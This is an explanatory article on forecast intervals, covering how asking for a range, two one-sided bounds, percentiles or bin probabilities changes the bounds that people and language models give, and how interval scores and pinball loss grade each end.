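# How the way of asking changes the lower and upper bounds that language models give in forecasts

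## What a forecast interval claims and how each end is scored

A forecast interval is a lower and an upper bound with a stated probability that the outcome will fall between them. Weather services and epidemiologists publish such intervals because a single best guess doesn't show how far off it may be. Researchers now ask large language models for them too. Qin and Andriushchenko (2026), in *QuantSightBench*, collected 1,000 questions with numerical answers and asked eleven models for an interval for each.

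Such a request can be worded in several ways, some of them logically equivalent, so the same beliefs should produce the same two numbers under each. But *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) cites several experiments in which the exact form of the question changed how far people's intervals fell short of their stated probability. Researchers have only more recently asked whether the wording also changes the bounds that language models give.

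### One question, three requests

One of the questions in QuantSightBench asks for the silver market's supply deficit in 2025, in million ounces. Imagine a forecaster who expects something near 120 and is unsure by a few tens either way. She might face any of these requests:

- Give a range that has an 80% chance of containing the deficit. She answers 90 to 150.
- Give a number that the deficit has a 90% chance of exceeding, and then a number that it has a 90% chance of staying under. She answers 90, and then 150.
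- Give the 10th and the 90th percentiles. She answers 90 and 150.

The first is the range format. The second is the two-bound format, in which each answer is a one-sided bound. The third is a very short percentile list. A percentile, or quantile, is the value that the outcome has a given probability of not exceeding. For example, the outcome has a 10% chance of being at or below the 10th percentile (p10).

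Her answers agree. If the deficit has a 90% chance of exceeding 90, it has a 10% chance of not exceeding it, so 90 is her p10. By the same reasoning, 150 is her p90. The deficit cannot be both under 90 and over 150, so the 10% chances of those two misses add up to 20%, which leaves 80% for the interval. (This ignores the chance of landing exactly on a bound.) Multiplying 0.9 by 0.9 to get 81% would be wrong, because that requires independent events and the two misses exclude each other.

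Two one-sided 90% bounds make an 80% interval. Statisticians write the stated level of an interval as 1 − α, where α is the total probability of a miss. With equal tails, the ends are the α/2 and 1 − α/2 quantiles, so a 90% interval runs from p5 to p95, and each end is a one-sided 95% bound. A model's "90% range" and its pair of "90% bounds" are therefore different intervals, and the pair of bounds should be narrower even from a perfect forecaster.

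Asking for an 80% range is equivalent to asking for p10 and p90 only under two conditions. First, the forecaster has to be coherent, meaning that her judgments obey the axioms of probability and logic (Mellers, Baker and colleagues, 2017, *How generalizable is good judgment?*). Second, she has to leave the same probability on both sides of the range, which a bare request for an 80% range does not tell her to do. The ranges from p5 to p85 and from p19 to p99 also hold 80% of the probability. Brehmer and Gneiting (2020), in *Scoring Interval Forecasts*, point out that for any continuous distribution, more than one interval holds the stated probability. The conventional choice is the equal-tailed interval, which runs from p10 to p90 in this case. Another natural reading is the shortest interval that holds 80%.

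The equal-tailed interval and the shortest interval are the same for a symmetric, single-peaked distribution but can differ widely for a lopsided one. For example, if waiting times follow an exponential distribution, short waits are the most likely and a few are very long. With a mean of 100 days, the equal-tailed 80% interval runs from about 11 to 230 days, while the shortest runs from 0 to 161. Even if her beliefs are correct, a forecaster who gives the shortest interval will see the true value fall above it 20% of the time and never below it. Qin and Andriushchenko say they asked for the range that should contain the true value with the stated probability, which doesn't specify how to divide the remaining probability between the two ends. If misses after such a request fall mostly on one side, the forecaster may have wrong beliefs or may just have read the question differently. When the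 request is for one-sided bounds or named percentiles, wrong beliefs are the only remaining explanation.

### Coverage, width and misses on each side

Coverage, which psychologists call the hit rate, is the share of a forecaster's intervals that contain the outcome. Good 80% intervals have coverage near 80%. When coverage falls short, the usual explanation is overprecision, meaning that the intervals are too narrow for the forecaster's accuracy. Moore and Healy distinguish overprecision from overrating one's own performance and from overrating one's rank among others. They report that people's 90% intervals typically contain the right answer less than half the time.

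Coverage is easy to compute, but a model can get perfect coverage by always answering "minus infinity to plus infinity", as Qin and Andriushchenko note, so the score has to account for width as well. Low coverage also doesn't show how to correct the intervals. Both ends may need to move outward, or the lower bound may be fine and the upper one far too low.

Misses below the interval and misses above it need separate counts. In *Assessing the conditional calibration of interval forecasts*, Allen, Burnello and Ziegel (2025) require misses below and above an equal-tailed interval to each have probability α/2, as well as the correct total of α. For an 80% interval, that means 10% on each side. These counts are small, so they vary a lot by chance. Over 100 unrelated questions, a perfectly calibrated forecaster expects ten misses above, but could get anything from about four to sixteen.

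### The interval score and the pinball loss

The standard way to grade width and misses together is the interval score, also known as the Winkler score. It is a penalty, so lower is better. For an interval from L to U at stated level 1 − α, and an outcome y:

interval score = (U − L) + (2/α) × (distance of y below L, if any) + (2/α) × (distance of y above U, if any)

The higher the stated level, the smaller α is and the more each unit of a miss costs. At 80% the multiplier is 10, and at 90% it is 20. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, recommend looking at the three terms separately, because a large penalty on one side can reveal a systematic bias. Forecasters of epidemics do this routinely. *EpiFlow* (2026), a framework for forecasting disease from wastewater measurements, splits a weighted version of the score into dispersion, underprediction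 and overprediction. (Underprediction means that the forecast was too low, so it corresponds to a miss above.)

A single percentile has its own penalty, the pinball loss. For a forecast q of the quantile at level τ:

- if the outcome is above q, the loss is τ × (y − q);
- if the outcome is at or below q, the loss is (1 − τ) × (q − y).

The penalty for a p95 forecast is 0.95 for each unit by which the outcome exceeds the forecast and 0.05 for each unit by which it falls short. The penalty per unit is therefore nineteen times larger for outcomes above the forecast, which should be rare.

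The interval score is the sum of these two losses, one for each end, multiplied by 2/α. If the outcome lies inside the interval, the loss is (α/2)(y − L) for the lower end and (α/2)(U − y) for the upper end. The sum is (α/2)(U − L), and multiplying by 2/α gives the width. If the outcome lies above U, the loss for the lower end is still (α/2)(y − L), but the loss for the upper end is (1 − α/2)(y − U). These add up to (α/2)(U − L) + (y − U), and multiplying by 2/α gives the width plus the penalty for a miss above. If the outcome lies below L, the same calculation with the ends swapped gives the width plus the penalty for a miss below.

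For example, a forecaster gives a 90% interval from 40 to 60, so α = 0.1, and the outcome is 70. The lower bound is a p5 forecast, and its loss is 0.05 × 30 = 1.5. The upper bound is a p95 forecast, and its loss is 0.95 × 10 = 9.5. The losses sum to 11, and multiplying by 2/α = 20 gives a score of 220. The direct formula gives the same result, adding the width of 20 to a penalty of 20 × 10 for the miss. The upper bound contributes 190 of the 220 points. The lower bound contributes the other 30 because, although the outcome was above it as forecast, it was far from the outcome.

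The score is the sum of one term for each end, so a given improvement in the upper bound lowers it by the same amount whatever the lower bound is. Researchers can therefore score each end separately when they compare ways of asking, even when the model gave both bounds in a single reply.

Which end of an interval scores worse can depend on whether the score uses raw numbers or logarithms. A common variant of the interval score uses the logarithms of the bounds and the outcome. Qin and Andriushchenko use it because benchmark questions range from interest rates to populations, and on raw numbers the populations would dominate the score. Logarithms keep the order of numbers, so p10 stays p10, but they turn distances into ratios. For a 90% interval from 40 to 60, outcomes of 20 and 80 both miss by 20 units, and each gets a raw penalty of 400. On the logarithmic scale, the penalty is about 13.9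 for the outcome of 20 and about 5.8 for the outcome of 80.

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) grades a whole predictive distribution, which is the full set of probabilities a forecaster gives to the possible outcomes. For every value, it takes the forecast probability that the outcome will not exceed that value, subtracts 1 if the outcome did not exceed it or 0 if it did, and squares the difference. It then adds up the squares. Bracher and colleagues show that a suitably weighted average of interval scores at many levels approximates the CRPS.

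### Equal coverage, opposite errors

Suppose the outcomes of one type of question are spread evenly between 0 and 100. Two invented forecasters, Ana and Ben, each give an 80% interval that never changes. The last row shows the equal-tailed interval for comparison.

| Forecaster | Interval | Coverage | Misses below | Misses above | Width | Average interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 to 82 | 80% | 2% | 18% | 80 | 96.4 |
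| Ben | 18 to 98 | 80% | 18% | 2% | 80 | 96.4 |
| Equal tails | 10 to 90 | 80% | 10% | 10% | 80 | 90.0 |

All three forecasters have the same coverage and width, but a planner who relies on Ana's upper bound as a 90% bound will see outcomes exceed it almost twice as often as the expected 10%. The interval score reflects a problem with Ana's and Ben's intervals, but both get the same score, and only counting misses separately on each side shows that their faults are opposite. If one forecaster answers like Ana on half the questions and like Ben on the other half, even the separate miss rates are 10% on each side. Allen and colleagues warn of this cancellation, and their stricter standard requires the right miss rates among all the occasions on which the forecaster gave the same interval. This is hard to check in practice, but breaking the results down by type of question is a rough substitute.

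Average width can also be misleading, because a method with narrower intervals can have a higher penalty. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, simulated a series whose next value is sometimes easy and sometimes hard to predict, and compared three methods for making 95% intervals over 100,000 forecasts each. All three had coverage within 0.1 percentage points of 95%. The method that used the true 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles at each step had an average width of 4.00 and an average penalty of 9.55. The second method, which minimised average width, had a width of 3.79 but a penalty of 10.64, because its interval shrank to a single point when the next value was hardest to predict. The third used the same interval whatever the current state of the series, with a width of 5.45 and a penalty of 16.09.

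### Two senses of honest uncertainty

So far we have compared intervals with outcomes, but an interval can also be compared with what the forecaster actually thinks. In *What is a good forecast?*, the meteorologist Allan Murphy (1993) called the match between forecasts and observations "quality" and the match between forecasts and the forecaster's own judgment "consistency". A forecast can have one without the other. Someone with badly overprecise beliefs may report them faithfully. A statistician can also widen a model's intervals by an amount computed from its past errors (conformal correction) and reach the right coverage with bounds that the model never gave.

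The second comparison is hard to make for language models because nobody can read a model's predictive distribution directly. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, tried a similar comparison for confidence expressed in words. They rated how decisive a model's written reasoning sounded and compared this with three estimates of its internal confidence, taken from its hidden states, its token probabilities and the agreement among repeated samples. On one set of expert-level questions, the model QwQ-32B answered 11% correctly. Its reasoning scored 0.55 for decisiveness on a scale from 0 to 1, and the three internal estimates were 0.82, 0.61 and 0.70. These figures are averages over reasoning steps, so they are not exactly comparable with the accuracy of final answers. Still, the wording seems to have been much too confident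 for the results but less confident than the internal estimates, so matching it to those estimates would have made it even more overconfident. The estimates also differ from each other by up to 0.21, so any claim that a model's stated bounds do or do not match what it "really" expects calls for caution.

Proper scoring rules connect the two senses. Under Gneiting and Raftery's definition, a rule is proper if a forecaster can never expect a better score by reporting something other than her true belief. The interval score is proper for equal-tailed intervals, as the upper bound illustrates. At the 80% level, raising the upper bound by one unit always adds 1 to the penalty for width, and it cuts the penalty for a miss by 10 if the outcome lies above the bound. Raising the bound therefore improves her expected score until she thinks the chance of an outcome above it is only 10%, which happens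 at her p90.

A rule that looks just as sensible can lack the property. Suppose the penalty is the interval's width plus a flat 50 for any miss, and a forecaster believes that the outcome is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. Her honest 80% interval, 10 to 90, has an expected penalty of 80 + 0.2 × 50 = 90. A single point has zero width and almost certainly misses, so its expected penalty is only 50, and she does better by feigning certainty.

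A language model that doesn't know the scoring rule has no such incentive, but the choice of rule still matters. *Scoring probabilistic forecasts* (2007) argues that only proper scores evaluate probability forecasts in an internally consistent way, whether or not they influence the forecaster. A proper score cannot detect a report that differs from the forecaster's belief, because it is calculated only from the bounds and the outcome.

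Asking the same question in equivalent ways also tests this, without waiting for the outcome. Suppose a model gives 90 and 150 as its p10 and p90 for the silver deficit, but gives 70 when asked for a value it is 90% sure the deficit will exceed and 170 for one it is 90% sure the deficit will stay below. The two pairs cannot both come from the same predictive distribution. Some of the gap may be chance, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so the test needs repeated answers to each wording.

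## Asking people for one range or for two separate bounds

*Overconfidence in interval estimates* (Soll and Klayman, 2004) compared the range and two-bound formats in people, using questions such as the year of the first hot-air balloon flight. Participants gave either a range they were 80% sure contained the answer, or a lower bound they were 90% sure the answer was above and an upper bound they were 90% sure it was below.

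The two bounds were separate only in a limited sense. The same person gave both together, so she remembered one when she gave the other and could check that the two years made a sensible pair. Most of the research on people doesn't cover the different case of a forecaster who never sees the other bound.

### The three experiments

The first experiment had 32 participants. Their 80% ranges contained the right answer 39% of the time, 41 points too few. Their paired 90% bounds, which should also have contained it 80% of the time, did so 57% of the time, 23 points too few. The change of wording therefore reduced the shortfall by 18 points, although it gave the participants no new information about balloons.

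In the second experiment, Soll and Klayman added a three-point format, which also asks for a median, the value that the truth is equally likely to be above or below. Coverage was 66%, but it varied with the order of the three questions. People who gave the lower bound, then the median and then the upper bound had 39% coverage, while the other orders gave between 60% and 83%. If that difference were real, the order of the questions would matter more than the format.

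It didn't hold up. The third experiment compared the two-bound format, with 51% coverage, and the three-point format, with 59%. The median helped in only one of the subject areas that the questions covered, and the order effect was gone. Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy*, also cite this null result: coverage was the same whether the median came before, between or after the bounds. (The detailed percentages for these experiments follow a 2003 draft of the article. An essay that the philosopher Matthew Mandelkern co-wrote gives the same 39% and 57% for the two formats.)

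The third experiment had no range format, so it can't show whether asking for two bounds works better than asking for one range. Later researchers describe the gain from separate bounds as small. Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010), in *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment*, call it modest, and Hu and Simmons (2023) write that separate bounds "slightly mitigated" overconfidence. The gain of eighteen points is larger than these descriptions suggest, but it comes from 32 people. Soll and Klayman also found substantial differences between subject areas and between men and women, so a figure from one set of questions may not apply to another.

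### Narrow intervals and uneven ones

A person's coverage can be low because her intervals are too narrow on average. It can also be low when their average width is right but the individual widths vary at random, because intervals that are too narrow lose more coverage than intervals that are too wide gain. In Soll and Klayman's example, an 80% interval contains the answer 66% of the time if it is made ten years too narrow, and 89% of the time if it is made ten years too wide. Someone who makes each error half the time has coverage of just under 78%, even though her intervals have the right average width.

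Those figures fit a normal, bell-shaped distribution whose correct 80% interval is 40 years wide. The same curve gives the coverage of other widths:

| Width of the interval | Coverage |
|---|---|
| 16 years | 39% |
| 30 years | 66% |
| 40 years | 80% |
| 50 years | 89% |
| 80 years | 99% |

Each added year of width takes in less likely values than the last, so coverage rises by less each time. The table also shows that the random errors would have to be very large to explain the first experiment by themselves. If half of someone's intervals were single points and the other half were twice the correct width, coverage would still be just under 50%, well above the 39% that people's ranges achieved.

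To separate the two causes, Soll and Klayman compared the average error implied by people's intervals with their actual average error. If errors follow a normal curve, a well-calibrated 80% interval 40 years wide implies that the true answer will lie about 12.5 years from the centre on average. If the true answers to many questions instead lie 31 years from the centre on average, the intervals are only 40% as wide as they should be. Random variation in width has little effect on this ratio, because intervals that are too wide offset those that are too narrow. Any shortfall in coverage that would remain after correcting the average width is due to that variation.

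Random variation contributed to the low coverage, but systematic narrowness was the main cause. In the worst cases, the intervals were only 40% as wide as people's knowledge justified. Under a normal distribution, that narrowness alone would reduce the coverage of an 80% interval to 39%, which happens to be the figure for ranges in the first experiment. The match is rough because random variation must also account for some of the loss.

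Asking for two separate bounds instead of one range can change both the average width of people's intervals and how consistent the widths are, and one may increase while the other decreases. The widths can become less consistent because people make two judgments, and either can be erratic. If separate bounds produce intervals that are wider on average but less consistent in width, some of the extra width goes to intervals that would have contained the answer anyway.

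Pooling several people's answers helps with uneven interval widths. Park and Budescu (2015), in *Aggregating multiple probability intervals to improve calibration*, re-analysed Soll and Klayman's data and found that several ways of combining intervals reduced overconfidence. One method, enveloping, takes the lowest lower bound and the highest upper bound in the group, which widens the interval. Averaging the bounds leaves the average width unchanged, so any gain must come from steadier widths and from centres closer to the truth.

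### A search for each bound

Soll and Klayman explain the format effect by proposing that each bound prompts its own search of memory. Someone asked for a range gathers evidence once and reports how far it spreads, while someone asked for two bounds searches twice and may find facts the second time that she missed the first. To name a year that the balloon flight almost certainly came after, she might think about when people could first make a large, light cloth bag. To name a year that it almost certainly came before, she might remember an old war in which armies used balloons.

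Suppose a forecaster thinks of three possible years, which are as good as random draws from a well-calibrated distribution, and reports the earliest and latest as her range. The true year is equally likely to take any of the four places in the order. It comes before all three a quarter of the time and after all three a quarter of the time, so the range covers the true year 50% of the time. If she thinks of six years, the range covers it five times in seven, or 71% of the time.

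If she thinks of three years for the lower bound and three new ones for the upper bound, the true year still comes before all of the first three a quarter of the time and after all of the second three a quarter of the time. Coverage stays at about 50%, even though she has searched twice.

Something more has to happen, and there are two possibilities. She might remember the first three years when she sets the upper bound, so that it is the latest of six. Misses above would then fall to one in seven, and coverage would rise to 61%. Or the question might steer her search, so that asking for a lower bound brings early years to mind and asking for an upper bound brings late ones. Memory should improve the second bound more, whereas steering should improve both, even for someone who has forgotten the first bound or never gave it.

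Other psychologists have built fuller theories on the same idea of small mental samples. Hansson, Juslin and Winman use it in *Naïve Sampling and Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration* to explain why people are far more overconfident when they produce an interval than when they judge the probability of an interval someone else has drawn. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* presents a model of judgment in which successive thoughts resemble each other, and the intervals people produce are too narrow because the percentiles of a small sample lie too close together. Both theories explain narrow ranges without assuming any difference in how people search. They don't by themselves explain why asking for two bounds should work better than asking for one range, since a person could take both bounds from the same sample.

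A second search doesn't automatically widen people's intervals. In *Fermian guesstimation can boost the wisdom-of-the-inner-crowd*, participants estimated quantities twice, each time with limits meant to contain 90% of the true values. Under one set of instructions, they had to consider why their first answer might be wrong before answering again. Depending on the condition, average coverage was 29.6% to 33.5% for the first estimates and 30.5% to 34.8% for the second. Most of the misses were below the interval. The participants gave a whole new range each time, so this was not a test of separate bounds. But if a second search were enough to bring neglected evidence into an interval, the second ranges should have had noticeably higher coverage.

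### Anchoring on a best guess

The main alternative explanation when Soll and Klayman wrote was anchoring, in which a person starts from her best guess, moves outward in each direction and stops too soon. Mandel and colleagues trace the idea to the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. Anchoring implies that people will give narrower intervals if they have to state a best guess first, because the guess is then fresh in their minds.

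Soll and Klayman's experiments don't support the anchoring explanation. Anchoring predicts that people do worst when asked for the median first, but in the second experiment they did worst when asked for the lower bound first and the median in the middle. In the third, the position of the median made no difference. In *Overconfidence in Estimation*, Block and Harper (1991) found that people who wrote down a best guess beforehand were less overprecise, which is the opposite of what anchoring predicts.

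Mandel and colleagues then ran a much larger test, with 550 people in the final samples of three experiments. Each participant answered 18 questions whose answers were percentages. Some were general knowledge, such as the share of an adult's bones that are in the head, and others were about other participants' answers, which nobody could look up. For each question, participants gave the lowest and highest plausible values and their confidence that the truth lay between them. Half gave their best guess before these three answers and half gave it afterwards.

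People chose their own confidence levels, so the researchers rescaled every interval to 80% confidence. For example, if someone gave a best guess of 50, limits of 30 and 70, and a confidence of 60%, the researchers multiplied the distance from the best guess to each limit by 80/60, which gives limits of about 23 and 77. The table shows the width of the original intervals, in percentage points, and the coverage of the rescaled ones.

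| Experiment | Width, guess first | Width, guess last | Coverage, guess first | Coverage, guess last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 42.0 | 42.7 | 62.4% | 67.6% |
| 1b | 43.6 | 41.4 | 67.5% | 67.1% |
| 2 | 38.6 | 41.9 | 60.5% | 64.3% |

None of the differences in width or coverage was statistically significant. In two of the three experiments, coverage was slightly higher when the best guess came last, so a small anchoring effect is possible, but it could not account for a shortfall of 41 points. Experiments that vary the order can miss anchoring, however, because a person may silently form a best guess and anchor on it as soon as she reads the question, regardless of when she states it.

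The study compared two orders, and nobody in it gave a single range, so it is not a replication of Soll and Klayman's first experiment. It does show how far separate questions are from a cure. Everyone answered separate questions about the lowest and the highest value, and coverage still fell 12 to 20 points short. (The proportional stretching explains a little of that. On a normal curve, going from 74% to 80% confidence takes more widening than the formula provides, but the difference in coverage is only about two points.)

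Separate questions also let people contradict themselves. In the first two experiments, about a quarter of the sets of answers were incomplete or out of order, for example with a best guess outside the person's own limits. Reminders that the lowest value should be below the highest helped reduce that share to 11% in the third experiment. The researchers excluded these answers and some of the people who gave them from the analysis, so the coverage figures describe the more careful participants.

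### What a request for a range rewards

The search and anchoring accounts both assume that people report the interval they believe in. Mandelkern and his co-author dispute this. They argue that a good answer in ordinary conversation has to be informative as well as true, and that these aims conflict most sharply when someone asks for a range. If a person is asked for a range for the population of the United Kingdom, "60 to 80 million" rules out more than "50 to 100 million", so she is tempted to give the narrower range even if she isn't 90% sure of it. If she is asked only for a number that the population almost certainly exceeds, she gains nothing by saying 60 million instead of 50 million, because either number fully answers the question.

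If that is right, the ranges people give lack what Murphy called consistency, because the wording of the question changes what they report but not what they believe. On the search account, the wording also changes their beliefs, because it leads them to think of more evidence.

Teigen and Jørgensen (2005), in *When 90% confidence intervals are 50% certain*, found evidence that intervals are too narrow at least partly because of how people report their beliefs. People could give a 90% interval and yet put their confidence in it at 50% or less. The intervals contained the true value even less often than that, so people's beliefs were also overconfident, but much less so than the intervals implied.

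The informativeness account is less convincing about one-sided bounds. A listener would normally find "more than 60 million" more useful than "more than 20 million", so the pressure to be informative should also move one-sided bounds closer to the best estimate, though perhaps less strongly. That would fit the 23 points of overconfidence that remained in the two-bound format, but the formats would then differ only in degree, and the account doesn't predict by how much.

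Another possible explanation is that a request for an 80% range contains the number 80, while the equivalent request for two bounds contains the number 90. People who take "90% sure" to mean just "very sure" would give wider answers to the second request. Teigen and Jørgensen's results count against this, because the width of people's intervals hardly changed over a wide range of stated confidence levels. If going from 50% to 90% makes little difference to the width, going from 80% to 90% is unlikely to produce an 18-point gain.

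Asking people what to exclude did widen intervals in Teigen and Jørgensen's experiments. People asked for a range think of plausible values, whereas people asked for an "improbable" high or low value, as in the fourth experiment, look for where plausible values end. Asking for a one-sided bound has the same effect. Part of Soll and Klayman's gain may therefore come from directing attention to unlikely values, which is similar to the steered search described above and doesn't require splitting the request in two.

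Haran's dissertation, *Subjective Probability Interval Estimates*, reports that the gains from earlier methods of reducing overprecision, including asking for separate bounds, disappeared when people went back to giving ranges. This suggests that people didn't form a lasting habit of searching more widely. Asking for separate bounds may change only what they report, or it may make them search twice for that question without changing how they approach the next one.

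Soll and Klayman later moved partly away from a pure search explanation. With two co-authors, they studied quantities that vary from case to case, such as commuting times in a city, in *Overconfidence in Probability Distributions* (Soll, Palley and colleagues, 2023). Participants had a roughly correct sense of how much commuting times vary, and they knew that they didn't know the city's true distribution, but they failed to spread their probabilities further to allow for that ignorance. They were overconfident even though they gave probabilities for ranges that covered every possible outcome, so they couldn't have overlooked any part of the scale. Bringing more possibilities to mind can therefore be only part of the remedy.

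### Later tests of one range against two bounds

In the most direct later test, Haran and colleagues asked 103 people in Pittsburgh to forecast the city's high temperature one month ahead. Each person gave a 90% range, a pair of one-sided 95% bounds, and probabilities for fixed temperature bands.

The separate bounds were 33.2°F apart on average, about 40% wider than the ranges, which averaged 23.6°F. Yet both formats had coverage of 73.8%, because the extra width was largely where it didn't help capture the true temperature. Eight people gave separate bounds that reached below 30°F or above 119°F, while only one person gave a range that did, and widths varied much more from person to person in the two-bound format. If the temperature turns out to be about 70°F, a forecaster who stretches her interval to 120°F greatly increases the average width but adds at most one interval that contains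 the true value. This is the random error that Soll and Klayman described, and here it seems to have cancelled out the benefit of wider bounds.

The identical coverage is partly a coincidence, as Haran points out. Sixty-three people gave bounds that contained the temperature in both formats and 26 did so in only one, so 13 succeeded only with the range and 13 only with the separate bounds. With numbers this small, the result is compatible with a true difference of up to about ten points in either direction. The ranges were only 16 points short of 90% coverage. If separate bounds had reduced that shortfall by the same proportion as in Soll and Klayman's first experiment, coverage would have risen by about seven points, which a study of this size could easily miss.

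The design may also have hidden a difference. Participants forecast the same temperature in every format, so they could have reused their earlier numbers, and the researchers did not record the random order of the formats. Everyone forecast the weather in just one city, where the actual highs on the relevant days were all between 67°F and 73°F. When the same researchers asked another group for 90% ranges for the temperature in Washington, DC, coverage was 29%. Results from a single weather question depend a lot on the actual weather.

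Teigen and Jørgensen's fifth experiment came closer to fully separating the two bounds. According to Mandel and colleagues, one group gave both bounds in answer to a single question, a second group gave only lower bounds and a third gave only upper bounds. People in the last two groups had no other bound to remember, stay consistent with or keep a reasonable distance from. The bounds from these two groups were further apart than those from people who gave both. This design is the nearest human parallel to asking a language model for each bound in a new conversation.

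Memory of the first bound can't explain that result, because nobody in those groups had given an earlier bound. The result is consistent with the question steering people's search toward one end of the scale. It is equally consistent with Mandelkern's account, since nobody had to keep a range informative. But the result only shows that the bounds were wider, not that they were more accurate. The Pittsburgh forecasters also gave wider bounds when they answered separately, and those bounds contained the actual temperature no more often.

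## Asking people for a best guess, or for probabilities of given ranges

Asking for the lower and upper bounds separately still requires people to come up with both numbers. In some other methods, people first give the most likely value. In others, they are given ranges and estimate only how probable each one is.

### A best guess on paper

*Overconfidence in Estimation*, by Block and Harper, reports that writing down a best guess reduces overprecision, contrary to what anchoring predicts. In the experiments, some participants wrote down a best guess before giving a range, some gave only a range, and some saw another participant's guess first. The table shows coverage for unfamiliar quantities, such as the area of Singapore.

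| Experiment | Stated level | No guess | Own guess | Another person's guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 34.6% | 46.1% | – |
| 4 | 50% | 35.0% | 46.7% | 32.9% |
| 5 | 90% | 34.5% | 43.8% | – |
| 6 | 90% | 34.8% | 45.2% | 30.8% |

Writing down a guess raised coverage, the share of ranges that contained the answer, by 9 to 12 points, and at the 90% level it made the ranges wider. But people told to make a guess and only keep it in mind had 35.0% coverage, the same as people given no such instructions. Another person's guess acted as an anchor, moving the centre of the range towards it, but did not significantly change coverage.

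Block and Harper suggest that the effort of producing a number makes people realize how little they know. On a ten-point scale, people rated their ability to estimate the quantity at 3.5 after writing their own guess, 4.3 without a guess and 5.1 after seeing someone else's. But self-doubt can't fully explain the effect, because rating their ability also led people to give wider ranges, yet those ranges did not contain the true value significantly more often.

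In the same series, a warning in capital letters not to be overconfident was enough to raise coverage for unfamiliar quantities by about ten points, from 28.7% to 38.3%. Asking for a best guess also doesn't always help. In *More-or-less elicitation (MOLE)* (Welsh and Begg, 2018), 31 students estimated how many circles were on a screen, and coverage was below 30% whether or not they gave a best guess first.

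Oddly, the 50% and 90% ranges in the table have the same coverage. The experiments used different participants and somewhat different questions, but people seem to have paid little attention to the confidence level they were asked for, as Teigen and Jørgensen also found. If so, it may be better to let people choose a range first and then ask how sure they are of it.

### Limits first, confidence afterwards

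Speirs‐Bridge, Fidler and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts*, tested a four-step procedure. The expert gives a realistic lower limit, a realistic upper limit and a best guess, and then says how confident she is that the truth lies between the limits. They compared this with a three-point procedure, in which the researcher sets the confidence level in advance, for example at 80%.

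Epidemiologists and public health specialists predicted rates of infectious disease in two studies, with 21 and 24 participants. In a third study, 34 ecologists and biologists predicted populations of marine invertebrates. On average, 68.1% of the experts' 80% intervals contained the true value, a shortfall of 11.9 points (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 20.3). Speirs‐Bridge and colleagues call this a substantial improvement on earlier research, but the earlier studies had different participants and questions.

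The direct evidence for the fourth step is weaker. In the second and third studies, the four-step procedure produced less overconfidence than the three-point one by about 0.6 standard deviations. The confidence interval for that difference runs from 0.04 to 1.18, so the true advantage could be large or close to zero. Mandel and colleagues asked members of the public almost the same four questions, and these participants' coverage fell at least as far short of 80%. Both shortfalls are still much smaller than the one for Soll and Klayman's ranges.

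### A probability for every bin

A more thorough change is to take the choice of limits away from the forecaster. In the SPIES method (Subjective Probability Interval Estimates), which Haran and colleagues introduced, she sees the whole scale divided into bins and gives each bin a probability, so that the total is 100%. The researcher then calculates an interval from her answers. For example, a forecaster might fill in these bins for the silver deficit:

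| Deficit, million ounces | Probability |
|---|---|
| Under 60 | 2% |
| 60 to 80 | 6% |
| 80 to 100 | 18% |
| 100 to 120 | 28% |
| 120 to 140 | 20% |
| 140 to 160 | 12% |
| 160 to 180 | 8% |
| Over 180 | 6% |

To get an 80% interval, the researcher starts with the most probable bin, 100 to 120, and keeps adding the more probable of the two neighbouring bins. The total probability rises from 28% to 48%, 66% and then 78%, when the interval covers 80 to 160. The next bin, 160 to 180, holds 8%, but only 2% more is needed, so the researcher adds a quarter of that bin's width, 5, to get an interval of 80 to 165.

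This interval is close to the shortest one that holds 80% of the probability, and it leaves 8% below and 12% above. If the probability is spread evenly within each bin, the same answers also give an equal-tailed interval from about 82 (p10) to 170 (p90). The researcher can choose the rule and the stated level later without asking the forecaster anything more.

Haran and colleagues compared 90% intervals from SPIES with 90% ranges in three experiments:

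| Task | Participants | Coverage, ranges | Coverage, SPIES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature in Pittsburgh | 103 | 74% | 88% |
| Temperature in Washington, DC | 116 | 29% | 74% |
| Years in which US presidents were first elected | 334 | 54% | 77% |

In Pittsburgh, the SPIES intervals also had higher coverage than the bounds the same people gave separately. They were slightly narrower, at 31.8°F on average, and their widths varied about half as much from person to person. The widths varied less partly because the calculation counted each open-ended bin at the edge of the scale as just 10°F wide.

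The bins may also have helped by giving people a clue to the answer. In the Washington experiment, some people saw bins from −15°F to 84°F and others from −65°F to 134°F. Both scales were centred on 34.5°F, and the actual temperatures were between 31°F and 40°F. The centres of the SPIES intervals were no closer to the truth than those of the ranges, which is evidence against the bins simply showing people where the answer was. But when the scale is centred on the truth, people who spread their probabilities widely could still be more likely to produce intervals that contain it.

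The experiment on presidents removed most of this advantage, because the correct years were scattered across the century and people giving ranges also had to stay between 1900 and 1999. SPIES still raised coverage by 23 percentage points, but it doubled the average width from 18 to 36 years. Haran and colleagues didn't calculate an interval score, so it's not clear how much of the benefit would remain after penalizing the extra width.

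The width of the bins affects the interval. In the Washington experiment, people with ten bins gave some probability to 4.2 of them on average, and people with twenty bins, each half as wide, gave some to 6.4. Covering the same temperatures would have taken 8.4 of the narrower bins, so the second group spread their probability over about a quarter fewer degrees. The total length of the scale mattered less. With 10°F bins, the intervals averaged 33.4°F wide on the 100-degree scale and 33.5°F on the 200-degree scale.

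Filling in bins doesn't reliably eliminate overprecision either. In the first experiment by Soll and colleagues, 594 people filled in bins, and their confidence still exceeded their accuracy by about ten points on average. Showing people the median improved their calibration, but only because knowing it helped them place their probabilities better. They spread those probabilities just as widely as people who hadn't seen it.

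Unlike the earlier remedies that Haran reviewed, SPIES may somewhat change how people think about later questions. People who had already used it for eight presidents gave ordinary 90% ranges 20.8 years wide for the next eight, compared with 15.6 years for people who started with ranges. Haran later found that this carry-over depends on what people know. In one experiment, participants saw a set of values before estimating how they were distributed. Their later ranges improved if they had seen the values for a moderate time, but not for a very short or very long time. Haran's explanation is that people start to doubt themselves when filling in the bins takes more detailed knowledge than they have.

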